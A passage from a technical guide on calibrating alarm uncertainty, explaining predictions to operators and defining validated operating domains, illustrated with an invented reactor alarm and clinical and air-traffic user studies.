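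The remedy is to calibrate each outcome separately. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* does this for "susceptible" and "resistant" bacteria. For the reactor, the limit for "event" would be set from past events only, so there must be enough of them. With nine events and a 10% error rate, k is 9 and the limit is the highest of the nine scores. With eight events, k is still 9 but there is no ninth score, so the method has to keep "event" in every set. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 events, more than most plants will ever record for a serious hazard.

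Even nine events are a bare minimum. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and they have only one. With nine events, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the true coverage of events is below 80%. With the 99 upsets, the true coverage of upsets will usually be between 83% and 95%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual argument assumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, which it describes as infeasible in clinics, and that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful in practice only when that set is very large.

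The same calculation can set the alarm threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two publicly available camera detectors on 4,306 images. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then set each detector's threshold so that it missed 5% of the fire and smoke images in a random half of the set, and tested that threshold on the other half. Over 200 repeats, both detectors stayed just within the 5% target, with typical thresholds of 0.28 and 0.42.

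At a target of 5% missed, the detectors raised false alarms on between 1.2% and 3.0% of harmless images, depending on the detector and on how it combined its findings in an image. At a target of 1% missed, they did so on between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some small or faint fires had a score of zero, and no useful threshold can catch those. The 5% was again an average. Both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, often the first sign of a fire, and a smaller share of the images with flames.

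A purchaser also needs to know which error a guarantee limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful runs to calibrate a failure alarm for robots, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

### When new cases are different

If new cases don't resemble the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer holds, and the prediction set gives no sign of this. Coverage could fall to 70% or 40% while the display still showed 90%. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which uses conformal prediction for the engine of a space launcher, lists this as a limitation. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight the calibration cases or adjust the limit after each observed error. The second approach needs prompt feedback, which a plant gets little of when overheating is rare and operators intervene before anyone can see whether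 the model was right.

Counting related records as separate cases has a similar effect. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* calibrates by patient, because several coughs from one person are not independent. For the same reason, 99 one-minute records from a single reactor upset count as one case.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task with different random starting values or different samples of the data. Where the data leave little room for doubt, the members give similar answers, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. Two invented cases show what the spread adds. In one, five models give risks of 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.83. In the other, they give 0.45, 0.66, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97. The average is 0.77 both times. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the total variance splits into two parts:

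p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Here pᵢ is each member's risk and p̄ is their average. The last term measures how much the members disagree, which serves as an estimate of the epistemic part. This term makes up 1% of the total in the first case and 21% in the second.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one neural network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but here they leave it on and run the same case perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time. This avoids training several networks, but all the runs must finish within the display's time limit, and the size of the spread depends partly on the share of units the designer chose to drop.

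Both methods measure disagreement between models, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the cooling pipe burst between the flow meter and the reactor, water would pour out and the meter could read +5.0. With temperature and pressure as in the present case, the reactor formula would give log-odds of −6.6, a risk of about 0.1%, even though the reactor had no cooling. In the training data, more flow always meant more cooling, so every member of an ensemble would have learned this relationship. If their weights for flow ranged from −1.0 to −1.4, their risks would range from 0.05% to 0.4%, and they would appear to agree closely. The conformal set would contain only "no event".

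On the log-odds scale, the ensemble members' spread is 2.0, compared with 0.6 for the same weights in the present case. Measuring disagreement on that scale might therefore give some warning, but a separate check on whether the input is familiar (described in a later section) is safer.

### Ways of showing uncertainty

The reactor's screen could show the same uncertainty in several ways.

| Format | Wording on the screen |
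|---|---|
| Percentage | Overheating risk 77% |
| Frequency | Of 100 past cases with a score like this, about 77 led to overheating |
| Category | High risk |
| Range | Overheating risk 71% to 83% |
| Abstention | Model undecided: check the second thermometer now |

Cao and colleagues compared percentages and frequencies as ways of showing an AI's confidence to 50 laypeople, who judged 15 pictures of skin marks before and after seeing the AI's answer. Higher confidence made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was shown as a frequency, but not when it was shown as a percentage, calibrated or not. No format protected people from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted them, 57% switched to its answer with frequencies, 61% with calibrated percentages and 44% with no confidence shown, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

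The study's frequency format also applied the confidence figure twice. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar cases to be benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. A reader might take the confidence to be 51 in 100. The study is therefore not a clean comparison of percentages with frequencies, and the simpler wording in the table still needs to be tested separately.

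In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. The difference between the study's conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and adding probabilities or explanations to the AI's answer did not measurably improve accuracy.

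Vague words seem to be the weakest way to show how sure a model is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews studies in which hedged language made people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike, without improving people's accuracy. It also cites evidence that people's acceptance depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on stated confidence. An operator who has dealt with ten false alarms this week will probably give little weight to a displayed confidence of 77%. A category such as "high risk" can work if it has a fixed numerical meaning and its own action in the procedure.

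A range is useful mainly when it crosses a threshold for action. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a patient whose risk lies between 0.3 and 0.95. The width of that interval may not matter if every value in it counts as high. If the reactor's procedure calls for action above 50%, a range from 71% to 83% takes time to read without changing what the operator does. A range from 45% to 97% would be worth showing because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

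None of these experiments involved operators under time pressure. An alarm that shows a calibrated frequency and a stated action is a reasonable first design to test.

### When the model should abstain

A model that abstains leaves the decision to a person. In an alarm system, it must signal that it is abstaining, because operators take silence to mean that all is well. Even an announced abstention can change what people do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions from case descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time when working alone, but 50% of the time when they were shown wrong predictions.

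When the software withheld those predictions and told the clinicians that it deferred to them, their accuracy partly recovered. But they left significantly more patients without needed treatment than when they worked without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The experiment used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would also let some wrong predictions through.

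An abstention should therefore come with a task, such as sending a colleague to check the reactor, and costs can determine when to assign it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the check costs €5,000 in time and delay, cutting the feed unnecessarily costs €50,000, and missing an overheating that the automatic shutdown then has to stop costs €100,000. If the risk of overheating is p, the expected cost is €50,000 × (1 − p) for cutting the feed and €100,000 × p for doing nothing. The check is the cheapest option for any risk between 0.05 and 0.90, provided that it shows in time whether the reactor is overheating. At a risk of 0.77, it costs €5,000, compared with €11,500 for cutting the feed and €77,000 for doing nothing. If there is no time for a check, cutting the feed is cheaper than doing nothing at any risk above one third.

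By these figures, the reactor's alarm threshold of 0.5 is too high. At the first plant, the 60 cases with risks between 0.2 and 0.4 currently raise no alarm, although 17 of them ended in overheating. Lowering the threshold would mean more checks, so the plant also needs a limit on the number per shift. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* starts with such a limit, an alarm in 10% of treatment sessions, which the oncologists thought they could handle.

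A system can use a second source of information to do part of the checking. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for a sepsis alarm in two emergency departments. A score of 0.75 or more raised an alarm at once. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searched the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The alarm then went off only if sepsis remained among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. In stored data, the positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. Results on 754 new visits in 2024 were similar. These figures measure the accuracy of the alarms, not patient outcomes.

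Waiting for more readings is another option, but it uses up response time. Gupta and colleagues' software issues a warning whenever the sepsis score passes 0.5 and an alert after three warnings within five hours. On the balanced test set, 82% of the warnings and 96% of the alerts were true. Requiring three warnings lowered sensitivity from 93% to 88% and cut the typical lead time before the onset of sepsis from six hours to four. If a reactor fault left ten minutes to respond, the system could wait for a second reading, but hardly for several hours of readings.

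*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on letting software silence alarms. It used 5,037 recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, of which 71% were false. The model keeps an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. Syed and Yasaei chose the suppression threshold so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of suppressed alarms would be genuine. On the standard test set, the model suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

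That 5% is a share of the suppressed alarms, but a doctor would rather know what share of the genuine alarms is suppressed. The two shares can differ greatly. In a larger set of trial runs with a limit of 10%, under 7% of the suppressed alarms were genuine, but these made up 690 of the 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16%. A specification should limit both shares.

The limit also failed for recordings without a usable pulse signal, where 7.5% of the suppressed alarms were genuine (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% where all signals were present. Syed and Yasaei note that suppressing no alarms in that small group would have little downside. Their study is retrospective, and they do not present the system as ready for bedside use.

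A limit on errors needs to be stated per unit of time. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a warning system for hidden road hazards that checks short windows of sound. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% false alarms per window corresponded to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of driving. These rates are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, but even the lowest is nearly five times the maximum of 12 alarms an hour that control rooms use.

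## Choosing between the methods by testing them with users

Operators have only a few minutes to take in reasons, counterfactuals and confidence figures. To choose between them, a designer can ask people which they prefer or measure which leads to better decisions. Many studies do neither. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

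For an alarm, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A display that makes people accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Whether that helps depends on how many of the alarms are true.

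### Three explanations of one patient's risk

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned early warning system. A patch would measure seven blood values in people with chronic heart failure, and a model would alert the cardiologist when the risk of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of the condition, passed 67%. The patch was not ready, so the team trained a model on 173 sets of laboratory results. They then explained one patient's risk with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an Anchor.

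An Anchor is a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the other inputs are. For the invented reactor alarm, the rule could be "temperature at least +2.0 and coolant flow at most −1.5". With both readings at these limits, the alarm sounds unless the pressure is below −1.0. Pressure is practically never that low when the reactor is so hot, so the rule almost always holds. If the software that searches for Anchors filled in pressures without regard to temperature, the rule would seem to fail in up to 16% of cases. The rule also covers few situations, about 15 in every 10,000 if the readings follow a bell curve. Unlike a counterfactual, an Anchor shows which readings were enough to raise the alarm.

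The table shows what the participants thought. Apart from the ranks, each figure is the number of participants, out of 15, who expressed that view at least once.

| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Showed how to use it in patient care | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Gave a complete picture | 10 | 8 | 5 |
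| Helped them judge when to trust the model | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Left them unsure what it meant | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mainly because they could read the bars and colours quickly. Ten found the Anchor too simple because it described the patient using only two laboratory values, which they already watched. The Anchor also gave the risk only as a range of 67% to 100%, which does not help a doctor decide which of two patients to see first.

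Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians valued the counterfactuals as a guide to action, but their counts only partly support this. Six participants saw pointers to treatment in the counterfactuals, compared with four for SHAP. But fewer participants said the counterfactuals showed how to use the prediction than said this about either of the other two methods. One objected that doctors can't directly influence the blood marker that was changed in the table. Another feared that a colleague might give a transfusion merely to raise the haemoglobin value. A counterfactual that lowers a reactor's temperature has the same flaw, because operators can't set the temperature directly. Six participants also misread the three alternatives as successive measurements of the same patient.

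Participants gave all of these opinions about a single case, after a short briefing on how to read each display. Eleven people felt that SHAP helped them tell when to trust the model, but they had seen only one prediction and could not check whether it did.

### Format and time pressure

The three explanations also differed in layout (a chart, a table of numbers and a line of text), so the ranking may partly reflect layout. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested this problem by comparing SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method, among members of the public and medical students. Occlusion-1 at first scored higher on trust and on how well people felt they understood it. Once the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people simply preferred text.

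The German cardiologists preferred a chart, so neither format is a safe default. The type of data also matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. An altered picture is probably easier to compare with the original than a row of altered laboratory values. To compare two methods fairly for an alarm, a designer should present both in the same format and at about the same length.

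Time pressure also changes what people want from an explanation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six illustrated scenes in which an automated home or office did something puzzling, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation for each scene. In one scene, a speaker was playing. The causal explanation was that no meeting was going on and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual was that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting.

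Participants had no overall preference between the two types. They favoured causal explanations in scenes with time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation, especially if they could make the change themselves. They rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 on average, against 2.94 for counterfactuals) but found the content of the two about equally useful (3.53 for causal explanations and 3.65 for counterfactuals).

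This does not mean that SHAP is best under time pressure. Trapp and colleagues' system followed fixed rules, so a "because" sentence gave the rule that had caused the event. A feature attribution identifies inputs that raised a score, which may only be symptoms. The time pressure was part of the story, and participants did not have to act before a deadline themselves. The researchers had also recruited them through personal contacts. Causal explanations did best in the first two scenes, so the order of the scenes may have affected the result.

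Two studies suggest showing a short reason first and the counterfactual on request. Eight of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted to combine methods, and one proposed showing SHAP first and the counterfactuals after a click. In *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts*, clinicians interviewed by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar situations, which is another reason to make the detail optional.

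### More acceptance, right or wrong

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured more than preferences. 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery, before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation, and each doctor saw six cases with each version. The doctors accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation.

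The experiment measured acceptance as weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the model's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Among senior doctors, weight of advice rose from 0.34 with the bare result to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. This is a good argument for translating SHAP bars into terms the plant's operators use.

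But weight of advice rises just as much when people move towards a wrong answer. A project on whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed shows that users can accept many more predictions than are correct. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten experienced clinicians assessed SHAP, a decision tree and a Bayesian network, which displays the probable links between its variables. According to Haas and colleagues' summary, they liked SHAP best because it seemed simple. Orlowska's thesis from the same project reports that clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. If both figures refer to the same predictions, the clinicians accepted at least 36 of every 50 wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

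### What explanations do to decisions

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals to decide, with advice from a tool, whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. The researchers deliberately included wrong advice. For the first five patients, the tool showed only a score and a recommendation. For the other five, it added a SHAP chart and a plot of past patients with their scores and outcomes. The additions did not significantly change the participants' trust in the tool, their satisfaction or their understanding of it.

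In each half, the tool wrongly recommended discharging one patient, because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19 and did not account for complications of cancer treatment. Eight of the 23 participants overrode the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 12 did so when it came with one. The explanations may have helped, but these were two different patients, and one case may have been easier to recognise. The cases with explanations also always came second, after the participants had had some practice.

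When participants agreed with the tool, their median decision time fell from 48 seconds without an explanation to 38 with one. When they disagreed, it rose from 61 to 84 seconds, although the increase could be due to chance. Some participants may have taken the explanation as confirmation and moved on, while those with doubts examined it. In a control room, such examination would be useful for false alarms, but only if it fits within the time available to respond.

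More recent experiments have found larger benefits from the prediction than from its explanation. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map of the image areas the prediction was based on. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

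In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with ten clinicians, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 with the model's estimate. Adding an explanation that compared parts of the image with training images reduced the error to 14.3 days, again not a significant improvement. The participants became slightly but significantly more confident.

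Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by behaviour, counting it as appropriate if a participant followed the model when its estimate was better than theirs, or did not follow it when it was worse. On average, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. The model alone had an error of only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy it. A test that measures only overreliance would miss this underreliance.

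Results also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A plant therefore can't select a display by asking operators about their background, and should look at each person's results as well as the average.

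The latest large comparison is less favourable to explanations. It was published in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026 and reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. According to Digital Health Insights, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images after seeing an AI prediction alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The written explanations made people more confident even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

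People also relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. As a possible remedy, HospiMedica mentions making users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. An alarm can't wait for that, because it has to tell the operator that something may be wrong. But the screen could first show the readings and the second thermometer, then show the explanation once the operator has marked the alarm as probably real or probably false. This takes a few seconds, and a plant should test it as a separate version of the display.

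Some results are positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. In one, the experimenters varied whether the recommendations were correct, and explanations improved participants' combined record of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Three of the 11 also reported overreliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

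### A heat map for air traffic controllers

Few experiments have tested the people who would answer an alarm in a control room. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Software proposed ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies possible routes and mostly keeps the best.

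A plain display showed only the proposed routes and the orders to give. A second display added a heat map of the alternatives the software had tried. Green areas showed where a changed route would keep the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas showed where it would not. A controller could use the map to check many counterfactuals at a glance, such as whether an aircraft could turn left when the software had suggested right.

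Brain-wave recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map. Participants were also more willing to use it, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The study detected no difference in how much they thought the displays would improve their work. In interviews, the experienced controllers came to favour the plain display because they feared the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants saw more use for the heat map in training and planning, where they have time to study it.

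A display can therefore lower measured workload even if experts don't want it during live traffic. Each person completed only one recorded scenario per display, after a warm-up. The study focused on workload, acceptance and willingness to use the tool, so it doesn't establish whether a heat map helps controllers catch a wrong solution.

### Confidence or reasons?

In Wysocki and colleagues' study, 22 of the 23 participants said before using the tool that they wanted to know how uncertain its recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features contributed to it. Ten strongly agreed that they needed to know the uncertainty, the highest such figure in the survey. The difference between the two preferences was not statistically significant, and the tool never displayed its uncertainty, so the study can't show which information would have led to better decisions.

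The closest comparison is the experiment in the previous section, where people recovered from an AI's wrong answers more often with probabilities than with a language model's explanations. That result favours confidence figures, but it may not apply to a ranked list of readings, which differs from a fluent paragraph. A plant should therefore include in its user test a version that shows a calibrated frequency and no reasons. If operators do equally well with it, the plant can leave out the more elaborate explanation and save them reading time.

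### A test to run before buying

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies of explanations and describes measures ranging from satisfaction and trust ratings to accuracy, completion time and workload scales. Ratings are useful for finding a label that nobody understands, but a purchaser who has to accept or reject a display needs data on the decisions users make with it.

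Hospitals can sometimes go further and measure harm. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which four Korean hospitals switched from usual care to an AI alarm at different, randomly assigned times. The researchers planned for 7,002 at-risk patients, out of about 72,700 admissions, so that they could detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests among those patients, from 6.7% to about 4%. Results should follow in 2027. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which passively displaying a risk score did not improve outcomes, so showing staff a good prediction does not always help patients.

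That trial will evaluate the alarm as a whole, not its explanation. A chemical plant could never collect so many cases of overheating, so it has to use a simulator. A reasonable test for the invented reactor alarm would work like this:

1. Recruit 25 of the operators who will use the alarm, from every shift and level of experience.
2. Prepare 16 alarms whose truth is known, and divide them into two equally difficult sets of eight, each with six right alarms and two wrong ones.
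3. Let half the operators answer the first set with the explanation and the second without it. The others do the reverse. Vary which display comes first.
4. Start the clock when the alarm sounds and stop after the five minutes that the plant's requirements allow. Keep the normal screens, the phone and some unrelated alarms running.
5. Record whether the operator accepts or overrides each alarm, how long it takes and how confident they are. Score right and wrong alarms separately.

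Users then make 200 decisions with each version of the display, 150 on correct alarms and 50 on wrong ones. Swapping the alarm sets between versions avoids the problem in Wysocki and colleagues' study, where the cases with explanations differed from those without. A third version, such as the calibrated frequency alone, needs a third set of alarms.

The wrong alarms used in the test largely determine what it can find. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads +2.0 when the true temperature is +1.1. With the true value, the log-odds would be −0.15 and the alarm would not sound. The model receives only the faulty reading, so it produces the same score (0.77) and contributions (3.0, 1.8 and 0.4) as in the genuine case. No feature attribution can expose this false alarm. An operator can find it only by checking the second thermometer, and a convincing list of reasons might discourage that check.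 The test should therefore include wrong alarms caused by failed instruments as well as cases where the readings are correct but the model is wrong.

The plant also has to decide before the test how to score an operator who sends a colleague to look. If the check would finish in time, it could count as a correct response to both right and wrong alarms, but the results should also include the time and effort it takes. Otherwise an operator who checks every alarm would get a perfect score.

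Operators in the test should know that some alarms are wrong, but not how many. Repeating the test a few months after installation would show whether their behaviour has changed. Five of the people Haas and colleagues interviewed stressed that trust builds slowly through continued use, which one session can't capture.

### A better score in the trial, a worse one in the plant

Suppose the test produces these invented results.

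| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms accepted | 120 of 150 (80%) | 138 of 150 (92%) |
| Wrong alarms accepted | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 145 of 200 (72.5%) | 153 of 200 (76.5%) |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raised the share of correct decisions. But three in four of the test alarms were right. If the positive predictive value in the plant is 15.4%, as in the base-rate calculation, most alarms are wrong, and the same behaviour has a different effect:

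correct decisions = PPV × share of right alarms accepted + (1 − PPV) × share of wrong alarms overridden

Without the explanation, users decide correctly on 0.154 × 0.80 + 0.846 × 0.50, or about 55%, of alarms. With it, they decide correctly on 0.154 × 0.92 + 0.846 × 0.30, or about 40%. The explanation raises accuracy by 12 percentage points on true alarms and lowers it by 20 on false ones, so it increases the number of correct decisions only if more than 62.5% of alarms are true (0.20 / 0.32).

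Some correct decisions, however, are worth more than others. Per 100 alarms in this plant, the explanation prevents about 1.8 dismissals of true alarms but leads to about 17 more unnecessary interventions. It would be worthwhile if missing a true event cost more than about nine times as much as intervening unnecessarily. With the invented costs used earlier, €100,000 for a missed overheating and €50,000 for cutting the feed unnecessarily, the ratio is only two, so the explanation would cost the plant about €660,000 more per 100 alarms.

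The results on false alarms matter most here and are the least certain. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the increase in wrong acceptances would run from about 1 to 39 percentage points. With the gain on true alarms held at 12 points, the effect in the plant could range from one more correct decision per 100 alarms to 31 fewer. The actual uncertainty is larger, because decisions by the same operator are not fully independent. A plant that expects mostly false alarms should put more of them in the test, even if this leaves fewer true ones.

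The calculation also assumes that operators would behave in the plant as they did in the test. After weeks in which five out of six alarms were false, they would probably accept fewer alarms, both true and false. The most useful check is to run part of the test over several shifts with a realistic share of false alarms.

### Which method for which question

The evidence is strongest on which explanations people like and weakest on whether explanations help operators make better decisions before a deadline. The table shows how each method addresses the five questions an operator asks after an alarm.

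| Operator's question | Method | How fast | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Calibrated frequency | Readable at once | Weak: small or inconclusive experiments, without operators under time pressure |
| Is it real? | Counterfactual for each instrument | Instant for a simple formula, but may need a long search for a neural network | Weak: Haas and colleagues and Trapp and colleagues measured preferences, and neither tested instrument checks |
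| What is wrong? | Feature attribution | Often within seconds; Wysocki and colleagues found quicker decisions when people agreed with the advice | Moderate for preference, weak for decisions; cannot reveal a faulty reading |
| What is wrong? | Anchor | Very quick to read | Weak: last of three methods in one interview study |
| What is wrong? | Prediction set of possible faults | Quick to read if the set is short | The coverage guarantee is statistical and does not show that people decide better |
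| How long have I got? | None of these; needs a calculation from plant data | Depends on the plant's own model | Outside these studies |
| What can I do? | Heat map of safe alternatives | Better suited to planning than to live work, in the view of controllers | Limited: 21 controllers, with lower workload but mixed opinions |
| What can I do? | Emergency procedure, opened at the right page | Quick if the system links it to the alarm | Hospital staff valued alerts that came with specific interventions |
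| Can I rely on the model here? | Abstention with a task attached | The message is immediate, but the task takes time | Moderate: 259 clinicians partly recovered from wrong advice but left more patients untreated; the attached task is untested |

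## Defining the validated domain and checking each case against it

An operator can find out whether to rely on the model under the present conditions only if somebody has written down the conditions it has to handle, tested it in them, and found a way to compare each new case with them. People in this field often use the word "domain" for any of four different sets of cases:

- The operational design domain (ODD) holds the conditions for which the designers built the model. Somebody has to write it.
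- The training distribution covers the kind of cases from which the model learned.
- The tested conditions are those in which somebody has compared the model's output with the true outcome. Where the model met its requirements, they form the validated domain.
- The model scope holds every input on which the model is in fact correct.

EASA defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component "is specifically designed to function as intended". It uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions of the complete system that contains the component. The idea of a model scope comes from research on runtime monitors, which run beside a model and accept or reject each case. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the model scope purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary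 would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

Four invented alarms from the reactor show how the sets come apart. A load change is a planned change in the rate of production.

| Case | In the written ODD | Like the training data | In the validated domain | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady production: alarm, and the reactor is overheating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steady production: alarm, but a harmless hot spell | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
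| Load change, with few such cases in the tests: true alarm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up: true alarm | No | No | No | Yes |

The harmless hot spell is an ordinary false alarm, which can happen even inside the validated domain. An operator who trusted the model during start-up because it had succeeded there once would be taking a risk that nobody has measured.

### Writing the domain down

EASA asks the applicant to list the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the conditions of the larger system. Some parameters matter only to the model, such as the contrast of a camera or the blur that vibration causes. The ranges can be narrower than the larger system's, to keep the model within conditions where it performs well enough. In exceptional cases they can be wider, because the extra data may improve the model. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another. Specialists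 in both the larger system and the model should review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

Developers largely decide how to do all this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes the lack of further guidance and proposes a fixed tabular language for both domains. A simple table would also work for the reactor. All its entries are invented.

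| Part of the domain | Entry | What the software can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Temperature, pressure and coolant flow each between −3 and +3 | The three instruments |
| Combinations | Pressure fits the temperature | A joint check, calculated below |
| Operating mode | Steady production and planned load changes | The mode signal in the control system |
| Equipment | Cooling surfaces cleaned within the past 12 months | The maintenance record |
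| Exclusions | Start-ups, shutdowns and any recipe that the test data lacks | The mode signal and the recipe number |
| Meaning of "event" | The reactor would pass its trip temperature within 20 minutes if nobody acted | Nothing at run time; the testers use it |

Only the first two rows concern the model's own inputs. A domain check based on those inputs alone would miss the other conditions, including the dirty cooling surfaces that can make a counterfactual misleading.

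EASA distinguishes two kinds of case that fall outside the domain, outliers and novelties. An outlier lies beyond the range of at least one written parameter, like a flow reading of +5.0. A novelty lies inside every written range but would fall outside if the ODD included a parameter that somebody forgot. If the plant had left out the row on equipment, a reactor with badly scaled surfaces would be a novelty, and no check against the written domain could find it. EASA expects the applicant to analyse novelties and, where appropriate, extend the ODD to include them.

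EASA's definition also covers the distribution of cases within the ranges. A plant that runs hot all summer can stay inside every range and still have a different distribution of conditions from the one its engineers documented. Its event rate may change too.

### Evidence for each region

Until someone has tested it, a written domain only describes where the system is meant to work. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". One overall figure is poor evidence for that. Suppose the 100 true events in the base-rate calculation came from three operating modes. The model caught 90 of them, and the plant requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The last column gives the lowest sensitivity compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

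| Region | Events caught | Sensitivity in the test | Could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady production | 80 of 86 | 93% | 87% |
| Load changes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 69% |
| Start-ups | 2 of 6 | 33% | 6% |

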